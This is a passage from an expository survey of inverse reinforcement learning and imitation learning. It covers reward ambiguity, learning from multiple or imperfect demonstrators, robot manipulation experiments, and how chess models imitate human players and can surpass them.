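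That guarantee disappears if the probabilities of outcomes change at all. Suppose that in the recordings a turn brings the plane out to the left or right of the runway's centre line equally often. A reward of 1 for either side fits the pilot's behaviour exactly as well as a reward of 1,001 for left and −999 for right, because both average 1. If the wind then shifts so that the plane comes out on the left 51% of the time, the turn is still worth 1 under the first reward but 21 under the second. Skalse and Abate proved that, after any such change, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can differ about as much as any two rewards can.

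A small change in the discount factor can do similar damage. For example, a reward might include an added bonus of 990 points for entering an area and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.99, the two cancel, so the addition doesn't affect behaviour. With γ = 0.98, each visit gives a net 10 points, and a robot might keep returning to collect them.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, examines what happens when the observer has the wrong model of the expert. In the standard models, misjudging how noisy the expert is does no harm, since it only rescales the inferred reward. But even a slight error in the discount factor or the outcome probabilities can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This matters because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future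 vary widely.

These are worst cases, and some depend on strange rewards like the 1,001 and −999 above. An engineer who could exclude such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, though Skalse and Abate point out that the exclusion must not rule out the true reward. They also proved that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward, but they concede in their longer paper that the proof concerns experts who are almost indifferent between all policies, which may be unusual. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

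Researchers have tried to improve these models by adding known features of human behaviour by hand or by learning the model from data, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One feature added by hand is people's aversion to risk. If a model leaves this out, a surgeon who takes a slower route around an artery might appear to value slowness.

### Rational, anti-rational or without a goal

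When the model of the expert has to be learned along with the reward, behaviour alone cannot determine the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's goal into actions, including the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward, but for any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

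The pilot could be fully rational and receive one point for every action he actually takes. He could be anti-rational, receiving minus one point for each of those actions and always choosing whatever scores worst. Or he could make wide turns without having any goal. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, including flights that nobody has recorded. Taking down the mast can show whether he turns wide for comfort or to avoid an obstacle, but it cannot show which of these three accounts is true.

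The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that it favours the wrong answers:

1. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
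2. Each of the three odd accounts needs only a few instructions beyond the policy, such as "one point for whatever the policy does". They are therefore close to the minimum.
3. A sensible account of a person needs much more detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to specify how large each such bias is.

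Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a rational pilot with reward R from an anti-rational one with reward −R. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations tend to treat people as fully rational, as if every decision anyone has made was the best available.

The first two steps and the sign reversal are proven, provided that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and even change their own minds about it. Even if the third step failed, R and −R would still be tied. Considering a program's running time as well as its length does not break the tie either.

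### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept for elite performers. Someone who has won a hundred tournaments was almost certainly trying to win, and a pilot with thousands of safe landings is not trying to crash. This rules out the anti-rational and goalless accounts, so the argument is less of a problem for experts than for people in general. But we can know that a champion wants to win without knowing which details of the champion's technique help. Allowing for random slips does not solve this, because a bad habit recurs in the same way each time.

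Another reply is to use evidence about how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens, and she calls his bet. Alice may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. These rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would show whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, as long as the variables meant what their names suggested. Nobody can read a brain that way, but there are partial substitutes, such as an eye tracker, which might show whether the pilot looks for the mast before turning.

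The observer could also ask the expert. A pilot who says "I go wide because of the mast" gives information that the observer could not get from watching any number of identical flights. However, to use the answer, the observer must assume that the pilot is honest and understands his own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases, and that the order of questions can change how they report their values. An expert's explanation is therefore useful evidence, but the observer should check it against behaviour where possible.

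### What weaker performers can add

Inverse reinforcement learning traditionally treats imperfect demonstrations as a nuisance. Poiani and colleagues show that these demonstrations can help if the observer knows roughly how much worse they are than the expert's. Their motivating example is a racing company that employs professionals, test drivers and talented young drivers.

If the professional takes action A in a single decision where a weaker driver takes action B, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the professional's choice shows only that R(A) ≥ R(B). Half of all possible reward pairs satisfy this. If the weaker driver is also known to lose at most 0.1 by choosing B, then R(A) − R(B) ≤ 0.1, and only 9.5% of all pairs satisfy both conditions.

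The same reasoning helps with the wide turn. Suppose a second pilot makes tight turns past the mast with passengers on board, and the observer knows that the pilot loses at most 5 points by doing so. Under the obstacle reward the pilot would lose 99, so the observer can rule that reward out. Under the comfort and habit rewards the pilot would lose only 2 and 1, so both remain possible.

A weaker expert helps only if they act differently from the best expert and score nearly as well. The extra information limits ζ in the formula for the feasible set but does not affect V, so much of the ambiguity that causes trouble under changed conditions remains. Poiani and colleagues also proved that learning the narrower set takes at least as many observations as learning from one expert, and can take many more if the weaker experts act unpredictably. The observer must also know the performance gap between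 the experts in the units of the unknown reward. A racing team could measure this gap in lap times, but if it is sure that lap time is the goal, it already knows most of the reward.

Poiani and colleagues still need one optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each demonstrator, they take all the rewards under which that person's performance falls short of optimal by no more than a declared amount. They then keep only the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set.

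They prove that the best policy is close to optimal under the remaining rewards in either of two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy, and the declared gaps are small. In the second, every demonstrator can be poor, but each seriously wrong reward must make at least one of them look worse than declared, and the relevant declared gaps must be close to the true ones.

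Kim and colleagues tested this second case in a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the rest. The researchers measured error as the gap, under the inferred reward, between the highest possible score and the score of the truly best policy. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum-entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum-entropy method tends to give higher rewards to more frequent actions, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one arithmetic tool correctly, and the learned score was higher for the right answer than for a nearly right one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

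This suggests that a group of specialists, such as surgeons who each excel at a different stage of an operation, could reveal a goal that none of them achieves alone. So far the evidence comes from simulated demonstrators who all share one goal. The method also depends on the declared gaps, which exclude the true reward if they are too strict. When nobody knows the gaps, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial. A constant reward passes every test, so the researchers choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be much worse. Because a constant reward always passes, the set of possible rewards never becomes empty, and an engineer would get no warning if one surgeon were minimizing blood loss and another were minimizing time.

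### More recordings and more varied ones

More recordings of the same situation give a better estimate of how often an expert takes each action. If the assumed model of the expert's slips is right, they also show how much worse the rejected actions are. But more recordings cannot separate explanations that always occur together, such as the passengers and the mast. Skalse and Abate's results already assume unlimited data, so collecting more does not remove the ambiguities they describe.

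Observing the pilot in varied situations can separate such explanations. In the table above, a flight with passengers and no mast distinguishes the obstacle reward from the other two, and an empty flight past the mast distinguishes comfort from habit. A pilot who cares about both comfort and the mast would turn wide on both flights, just like a pilot with the habit, so the observer would also need a flight with neither passengers nor a mast. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's result that observing an optimal agent under every possible set of outcome probabilities determines its reward completely, except for the zero point and scale, which do not affect its decisions. No real expert can be observed under that many conditions, but a flight simulator could easily provide flights without the mast.

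Suppose the pilot turns wide in all four situations. He may value the familiar turn for its own sake, or he may want to save fuel but be unable to break the habit. Both explanations predict the same flights in every situation, so recording more flights, or more varied ones, would not show which is right. The difference doesn't matter if a robot only has to fly like the pilot. But if it is supposed to fly better by the pilot's own standards, its designers have to decide whether the wide turn is part of his goal, using what he tells them or their own assumptions about what pilots want.

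## Experiments on whose behaviour a model adopts when demonstrators differ

When every recording comes from one person, it is clear whose behaviour the model is learning. In 2026 the Chinese company Agilink, a spin-off of the robot maker AgiBot, asked Fu Xianghong, a master of Suzhou silk embroidery, to train its robot hand. Kardoudi (2026) reported in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* that the hand learned to thread a needle, divide strands of silk, mount the fabric on a frame and sew stitches.

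The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026) reports in *机器人“拜师”苏绣！最细的活，最硬的考题* that the eye of the needle is 0.15 millimetres wide. The hand can make 21 independent movements and has touch sensors from its fingertips to its palm. Splitting a thread into sixteen strands takes four rounds of halving. The hand did the first two or three by itself and the rest with the embroiderer's help. For picking up threads, the engineers combined reinforcement learning with earlier recordings of a person controlling the hand remotely.

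The live footage of the lesson shows that the hand can make these movements at least once. But 智东西 doesn't give the number of attempts, and a hand that succeeds once in fifty tries could produce the same video as one that succeeds every time. It also doesn't report who controlled the hand for the remote recordings, or how much of the result came from reinforcement learning. Showing that the hand adopted Fu's technique in particular would require comparing its stitches with hers and with another master's. The company also has a commercial interest, and the headline of the press release announcing the lesson advertised more than 15,000 robot hands shipped (AGILINK, 2026).

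### How two good answers average to a bad one

With several demonstrators, a model may end up copying none of them. Suppose an obstacle one metre wide stands straight ahead. Half the demonstrators pass one metre to the left of its centre (−1) and half pass one metre to the right (+1). A policy that outputs a single number *a*, and that engineers train to minimize squared error, has an average error of

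½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

The average error is lowest at a = 0, the centre of the obstacle. Hitting the obstacle gives an average error of 1, while passing safely on the right, as half the experts did, gives 2. More recordings would only confirm that the experts' average is zero.

An uneven split does not necessarily help. If demonstrators pass on the right in a share *p* of the recordings, the best single answer is 2p − 1 metres to the right of the obstacle's centre. The obstacle extends half a metre to each side, so the policy hits it unless demonstrators pass on the same side in more than 75% of the recordings. At 80%, the policy passes 0.6 metres from the centre, closer than any demonstrator did.

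The usual objective of behavioural cloning, −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ), does not require the policy to average the demonstrated actions. It is equivalent to squared error only if the policy must represent the possible actions with a single bell curve of fixed width. A mixture policy can combine several bell curves, each with its own centre and weight, so in the example it could put half its probability near −1 and half near +1. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the chance of drawing an action that hits the obstacle is less than one in a million. With a single bell curve wide enough to cover both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, that chance is 38%.

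A diffusion policy achieves the same thing by starting with random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them until they form a plausible action. Some starting numbers lead to a pass on the left, others to a pass on the right, and few to the middle.

Action chunking helps a policy stay on one path around an obstacle. If the view barely changes over the first ten steps and the policy samples left or right independently at each step, with equal probability, it goes the same way all ten times in only one run out of 512. If it samples all ten steps together, the direction is chosen only once. Chunking alone does not remove the averaging problem, because the average of a left path and a right path still goes through the obstacle.

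All these policies still have to choose a style. If demonstrators go right in 70% of the recordings, a policy that samples from what it has learned goes right about 70% of the time, and one that always takes the most likely action goes right every time.

### One operator against six

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared policies trained on one person with policies trained on several. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by controlling a simulated robot remotely. For most of the tasks, six other sets of 50 came from two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two inexperienced ones, making 300 in all. The researchers trained an ordinary cloned policy and one with a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier observations. These are the success rates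 when the policies received the exact positions of the objects:

| Task | Ordinary policy, one operator | Ordinary policy, six operators | Policy with memory, one operator | Policy with memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

The six operators supplied 50% more demonstrations, but no policy in the table did better with their data. When the policies had to use camera images, the gap on the hammer task was wider, with the memory policy falling from 72% to 42%.

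Part of the problem was the same as in the obstacle example. The policies with memory normally used a mixture of bell curves. When the researchers replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, success on the six-operator hammer task fell by 58% in relative terms, which would take it from 65% to about 27%. Memory probably helped for a related reason, since a policy that retains its earlier observations can continue in the style it started with. In the driving experiments described earlier, a record of the recent past made policies worse, so whether memory helps seems to depend on the task and the data.

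The comparison does not isolate the effect of having several demonstrators, because the group of six also included less skilled people. A clean test would need several operators who were each as skilled as the single one. Each figure is the best success rate reached at any point during training, averaged over three runs, and an engineer without a simulator could not find that point as easily.

### Differences in speed

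Demonstrators who follow the same path may still move at different speeds. In the time one person moves a slice of bread ten centimetres, another may move it thirty. A policy that predicts a fixed number of steps at a time is then trained on two conflicting targets for the same image.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when this conflict is removed. They trained a small network to predict the usual speed from the camera images, then stretched or compressed the recorded movements to match it. Their method deliberately averages speeds, which is harmless if an intermediate speed also works, but it keeps different paths separate.

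The team tested evening out the speeds of demonstrations on a real robot that wiped a table, folded shorts, poured water and made a sandwich. Each policy had ten trials in each of three settings per task, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. Evening out the speeds in both the general training data and the recordings of the four tasks raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as the team gained by using two and a half times as much general training data. Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32. In a further test on two of the tasks, 60 adjusted demonstrations worked better than 120 unadjusted ones.

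Shi and colleagues conclude that differences between demonstrators can hinder learning, but their experiment supports the narrower claim that inconsistent speed hinders it. They did not compare one demonstrator with many, and one person's speed also varies between attempts. They kept differences in path because they regard these as legitimate alternative strategies, but did not test the effect of removing them.

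Shi and colleagues say the method cannot be applied to fast-changing tasks such as table tennis, where a change of speed is part of the action. Top performers may vary their movements for good reasons, so treating all variation as noise could remove part of the skill.

### Which recordings to keep

Mandlekar and colleagues used the nut task to test whether discarding the weakest operators' demonstrations helps. They started with 100 demonstrations by the two experienced operators and added 100 by the two inexperienced ones. The ordinary policy's success rate fell from 59% to 47%, but the rate for the policy with memory rose from 66% to 73%. Adding 100 demonstrations by the adequate operators instead gave the policy with memory 74%. The value of a weak operator's demonstrations therefore depends on the learner as well as the operator. No combination of 200 demonstrations from the mixed group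 matched the single experienced operator's 200, which gave 84%.

The inexperienced operators were slow and clumsy, but they were doing the right task. Another test included failed attempts. One operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one in which the can landed outside the bin. The policy with memory succeeded 70% of the time after training on both kinds of attempt, compared with 99% after training on 100 demonstrations by the two experienced operators.

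Two methods of offline reinforcement learning, which learn from recorded attempts and their rewards without making new attempts, succeeded 45% and 6% of the time, worse than plain imitation. The researchers gave both methods information about which attempts succeeded, and in principle this should have let them sort the good from the bad. An engineer could delete the failures here, but that would not work for recordings in which a good operator makes one bad movement on the way to success.

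Selecting recordings that seem relevant can also lower performance. Shi and colleagues compared two ways to choose a tenth of over a million recordings for general training. Taking a random tenth of the recordings from every task led to a later average score of 0.46. Taking the tenth of tasks that best matched the skills in the final test led to a score of 0.36, even though more of those recordings contained the relevant skills (71% against 59%). The random sample covered a wider range of tasks and skills, which apparently mattered more. Variety in tasks and settings can therefore be useful even when variety in people's speed is not.

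Recent chess research shows another danger of discarding awkward data. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained Maia-3 to predict human moves, but left out moves made after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds because time pressure makes play more erratic. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) presents a model that also takes information about time as input. On 1.49 million positions, its accuracy was 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3's overall and 4.92 points higher when players were in severe time trouble.

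The two models also differed in dataset size and training method, so the missing data cannot explain the whole gap. But when the researchers shuffled the time information between positions, 4.3 of the 4.9 points disappeared. Some of the apparent noise was therefore a predictable response to the clock. Surgeons' predictable responses could also be mistaken for noise if an engineer discarded hurried or hesitant recordings without noting the cause.

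### Separating the goal from the style

Instead of choosing between demonstrators, a learner can try to work out what they have in common. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, developed a form of inverse reinforcement learning called REPRESENT that gives each demonstrator *i* a reward function with two parts:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ.

R₀ is the task reward, which all demonstrators share. R̃ᵢ is the reward for demonstrator i's own strategy, and αᵢ is the weight on that reward. For two people moving a kettle, R₀ might reward getting it closer to the right burner, while one person's R̃ᵢ rewards holding the handle and the other's rewards pushing its body.

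The method has three stages:

1. For each person separately, it infers a first estimate of the reward and trains a policy on it.
2. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy and fits a smooth curve to the falling scores. This gives a range of performances from better to worse without anyone having to rate them.
3. It trains the shared and personal rewards together to reproduce those scores. One penalty keeps the personal parts small, so that the shared part explains as much as possible. Another term makes each person's reward distinguish that person's demonstrations from everyone else's.

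A standard reinforcement learning method then trains a new policy on either the shared reward, so that the robot follows only the common goal, or one person's combined reward, so that it also keeps that person's style.

Xue and colleagues tested this on three simulated machines, using computer-generated demonstrators with two imperfect strategies. On a running robot, the demonstrators scored 1,208 on average, behavioural cloning on the merged recordings scored 960, and the policy trained on the shared reward scored 3,540. On a hopping robot, the corresponding scores were 1,393, 1,102 and 1,692. Cloning with memory did worse than ordinary cloning on all three machines, whereas Mandlekar and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Xue and colleagues suggest that its larger network had too little data to learn from such varied demonstrations.

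Merging the strategies also made the goal harder to infer. For the hopping robot, an earlier method that assumes a single strategy learned rewards that correlated with the true reward at 0.93 and 0.92 when it was trained on each strategy separately. When it was trained on both together, the correlation fell to 0.58. The shared reward in REPRESENT had a correlation of 0.95.

The kettle example comes from the one test with human demonstrators, who used a keyboard to control a simulated arm. Scores in this test are negative, and closer to zero is better. The two strategies scored −123 and −174, and REPRESENT's versions of them scored −122 and −169. The policy trained on the shared reward scored −106. Most of the gain therefore came from dropping the personal styles. Cloning did far worse, at −468 and −529.

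These demonstrators were deliberately imperfect or ordinary users, so the results do not show that the method can improve on elite performers. The method also requires each recording to be labelled by strategy, and the researchers tested at most three strategies, always in simulation. Because it relies on a shared reward, it cannot distinguish the goal from a habit that every demonstrator has, such as an unnecessary movement that all the surgeons in a hospital learned from the same teacher. Its advantage depends on demonstrators having different habits, much as some models that imitate chess players benefit when those players make different mistakes.

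### Chess models with a chosen target

In chess, researchers have trained models to copy players of a chosen skill level. The online platform Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, which measure skill from past results. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one rating band. Each network is meant to play as a typical player of that strength would, including the mistakes. The best network correctly predicted just over 52% of moves.

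Later versions of Maia use a single network and take the players' ratings as an input. Monroe and colleagues report that, on the same set of 884,049 positions, the original Maia networks predicted 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and Maia-3 predicted 57.1%. They also resampled the training games so that all skill levels counted equally, because players of middling strength play most of the games and would otherwise have dominated.

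A perfect score is impossible because, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, the same player does not always make the same move in the same position. The rating also leaves out everything that distinguishes players of equal strength.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, therefore trained a separate copy of Maia further on the games of each of 400 players. On games not used in training, these personal models predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than the Maia network for the nearest rating band. The gain depended heavily on how many games a player had supplied:

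| Games by the player | Nearest rating-band model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, a network trained to predict one chess player predicted that player less accurately than a network trained to predict everyone of similar strength, probably because it memorized details of too small a sample. A surgeon who operated every day would take nearly 14 years to perform 5,000 operations, although each operation involves far more separate movements than a chess game.

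The personal models learned something specific to their players. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, the researchers could identify which of the 400 players it was by checking which model predicted the moves best, and they were right 98% of the time. Using only the player's serious mistakes, they were right 99% of the time. Familiar openings made the task easier, and accuracy fell to 55% when the test left out roughly the first 15 moves by each side. A personal model predicted its own player's moves better than the general model did, but it was worse at predicting other players' moves.

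Newer methods need much less data from the player being modelled. According to *Matilda* (2026), a model called Maia4All can predict an individual's moves after seeing only about 20 games, by starting from other players whom the individual resembles. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) explains that those other players need around 2,500 games each. The 20 games are enough only because the model has already learned how players tend to differ.

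McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that early attempts to model grandmasters gained less than their models of ordinary players. They suspect that a conventional chess engine, which looks for the best move, already predicts the strongest players well because they so often choose a near-perfect move.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues tried to model 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They kept Maia-2 fixed and trained only a short list of numbers for each player, starting from the list Maia-2 uses for its highest rating band. Average accuracy on games not used in training rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. The largest gain was 1.4 points, for Alexander Alekhine, and accuracy fell slightly for three players. The method could change much less of the network than McIlroy-Young and colleagues did, so these results do not prove that champions lack a recognizable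 style.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of moves, using a distance that is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for completely different ones. Two sets of games by the same player were 0.046 apart on average, and no two players were closer than 0.101. Training on a player reduced the model's average distance from that player from 0.159 to 0.141. Letting the model look ahead before moving reduced it to 0.101, about the distance between the two most similar champions, but also cut its accuracy to 26.3%. They caution that some of the improvement may come from look-ahead spreading the moves out more evenly, which would lower the distance without making the model play more like Fischer or Kasparov.

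## Chess, Go and simulated experts where the copy beats its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models to imitate human games, as the makers of Maia had, but two of their three models played far better than anyone in the training data. To define this transcendence formally, let R(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns, and let π₁ to πₖ be the policies of *k* demonstrators. A learned policy π̂ transcends them if

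R(π̂) > max R(πᵢ).

### Why a perfect copy scores only the average

Suppose that every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the recordings in every situation. With unlimited data, behavioural cloning then learns the average of their policies:

π̂(a | o) = (1/k) Σ πᵢ(a | o).

Acting on this average is the same as picking a demonstrator at random before each decision and doing what that person would do. The copy's reward is therefore the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three players score 50, 60 and 70, the copy scores 60. A larger network or more games would not help, because the copy already reproduces the demonstrators' average behavior exactly.

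This proof assumes equal shares, and Zhang and colleagues note that a model might beat its demonstrators if some of them had more weight in some situations than in others. The proof also scores each decision separately, in situations fixed beforehand. In a real game, the copy's own moves affect which positions come up, and it could do worse than any of the players by switching between their plans.

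### Low temperature as a majority vote

A model that outputs probabilities can adjust them before sampling. Language models usually do this with a setting called temperature (τ), which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the favourite rises to 66% at τ = 0.5 and to 99.4% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the chance of playing the most probable move, the one with the most support among the demonstrators, approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low enough temperatures beats the best demonstrator if and only if always playing that move does.

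How much the vote helps depends on whether the demonstrators make the same mistakes. Suppose three experts each have a settled answer in every position, each is right in 60% of positions, and there is only one tempting mistake to make. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are right in

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

of positions. If they all go wrong in the same positions, the vote is right in 60%, exactly like each of them alone. With independent errors, a vote among 25 such experts is right 84.6% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98%. With shared errors, the figure stays at 60% however many experts vote. Voting can also make things worse. If each of the three experts were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time.

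The same mechanism can improve on a single expert. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who plays the best move most of the time but sometimes picks a move at random. If there are ten legal moves and the expert picks at random half the time, the best move appears in 55% of the recordings and each of the others in 5%. A low-temperature copy plays the best move every time. Even an expert who picked at random 90% of the time would play the best move 19% of the time and each alternative 9%, so the copy would still play the best move every time. Some policies cloned from pilots may have flown more smoothly than the pilots did because copying removed random slips in this way.

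The proof requires mistakes to be spread evenly over all the moves. If an expert has a bad habit, the habitual move is the most common one in the recordings, and lowering the temperature leads the copy to make it more often than the expert did.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a copy can outperform specialists who each play perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all the others. With five specialists and ten legal moves, the copy gives the best move a probability of 28% (20% from the relevant specialist and 8% from lucky guesses by the rest) and every other move 8%. Sampled at low temperature, the copy therefore picks the best move in all five kinds of position, whereas each specialist reliably does so in only one.

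### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on a dataset of about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters, which is small for a language model, using only games by players rated up to a chosen limit. ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 are named for their limits.

The models learned to predict the next character in text records of chess games. The text included each game's result but not the players' ratings, and the models never saw a board or received the rules of chess. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. They had first worked out each level's rating from games against Maia. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

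At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere the paper gives a figure nearer to 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Even at 1450, ChessFormer 1000 would be rated 450 points above the best players it had learned from, a lead that corresponds to scoring roughly 93% in a match. As the theory predicts, these two models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its teachers at all.

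These ratings come only from games against Stockfish at three reduced strength levels. A weakened engine may make different mistakes from a person, so the models might score somewhat differently against human opponents. This seems unlikely to cause an error of 450 points, but the uncertainty matters more for ChessFormer 1300, which gained about 200 points. The rating of Stockfish's lowest level alone was uncertain by about 45 points.

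To find where the improvement came from, the researchers analyzed 100 games by ChessFormer 1000. They used Stockfish to compare the chance of winning after each move it made at the low temperature with the chance after each of 100 moves it might have made at τ = 1. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large gains in a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

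The comparison to a vote is less exact in the middle of a game. After about 15 moves, nearly every chess position is unique, so the training data contains only one player's move for it. Anything like a vote can occur only if the model treats similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together in the network's internal representation. This suggests that the network groups positions usefully, but it does not directly show that the network combines different players' choices.

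### Why the strongest teachers gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed to improve on its teachers because those players played too much alike. They describe a 1000-rated player as someone who can count as a "noisy" 1500-rated player, but they don't think the same holds between 1500 and 2000. If so, 1500-rated players would mostly share the mistakes that separate them from 2000-rated players, and a vote among them wouldn't correct those mistakes.

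To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, using normalized entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂ N.

Here p(a) is the share of players who chose move *a*, and N is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all the legal moves are equally popular. With 20 legal moves, an even split between two of them gives 0.23. The researchers took a million games from each dataset and averaged H over the roughly 3,000 positions that came up more than 100 times. Average diversity fell as the dataset's cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

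The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. There were only three chess models, and their datasets differed in skill as well as diversity. The measurement mainly covers openings and some endgames, because few other positions recur often enough, but many decisive blunders presumably happen in the middle of the game. Entropy also rises when players split between two equally good moves, and a vote then has no errors to remove. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so a small network that plays without seeing the board may have trouble getting much further, whoever its teachers are.

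In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues varied the experts' diversity directly. Five artificial experts sorted random data into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the correct rule, and a simple model learned from their answers. The model beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This result supports the proposed mechanism, but the distortions were independent by design, so it cannot show how independent the errors of real chess players are.

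### Specialists and combined knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources. Denoising removes independent errors by a vote. In selection, the model follows whichever source is most reliable on a given question. In generalization, it combines what several sources know to answer a question that no single source could.

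The researchers tested these ideas with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not already have learned the answers. Each simulated expert had its own version of the facts, some correct and some corrupted, and wrote short paragraphs from it. The researchers then trained a model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete facts such as a particular person's birthplace.

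In the denoising test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% when it sampled at τ = 1. Voting works here because the experts' wrong answers are scattered. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 spread their answers over many different names. If those 80 had all believed the same falsehood, it would have been the most common answer by far.

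As Abreu and colleagues point out, people outside a field often do share misconceptions about it. Selection can overcome this if the people who know a subject also supply most of the data on it. For two experts, *a* and *b*, the paper proves that selection can beat both only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

where r(a) is how well expert *a* does in a given situation and g(a) is the share of the training data in that situation that comes from *a*. In plain terms, the better expert in a situation should tend to be the one who supplied more of the recordings of it.

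Suppose a surgeon makes the right choice in 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of cases with a crossing artery, while a colleague has the opposite record. If the two kinds of case are equally common, each surgeon is right 70% of the time. If each supplies half the recordings of each kind, a model that imitates them exactly is also right 70% of the time. If each instead supplies 80% of the recordings in their stronger area, the model is right 82% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), with no change in temperature. Hospitals that refer unusual cases to specialists may produce data with this pattern by default, but a research project that asks every surgeon for the same set of demonstrations would not.

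In their experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas. Each expert had only 1% or 10% of all the facts right, concentrated in certain areas, and mostly wrote about those areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, but it fell as experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

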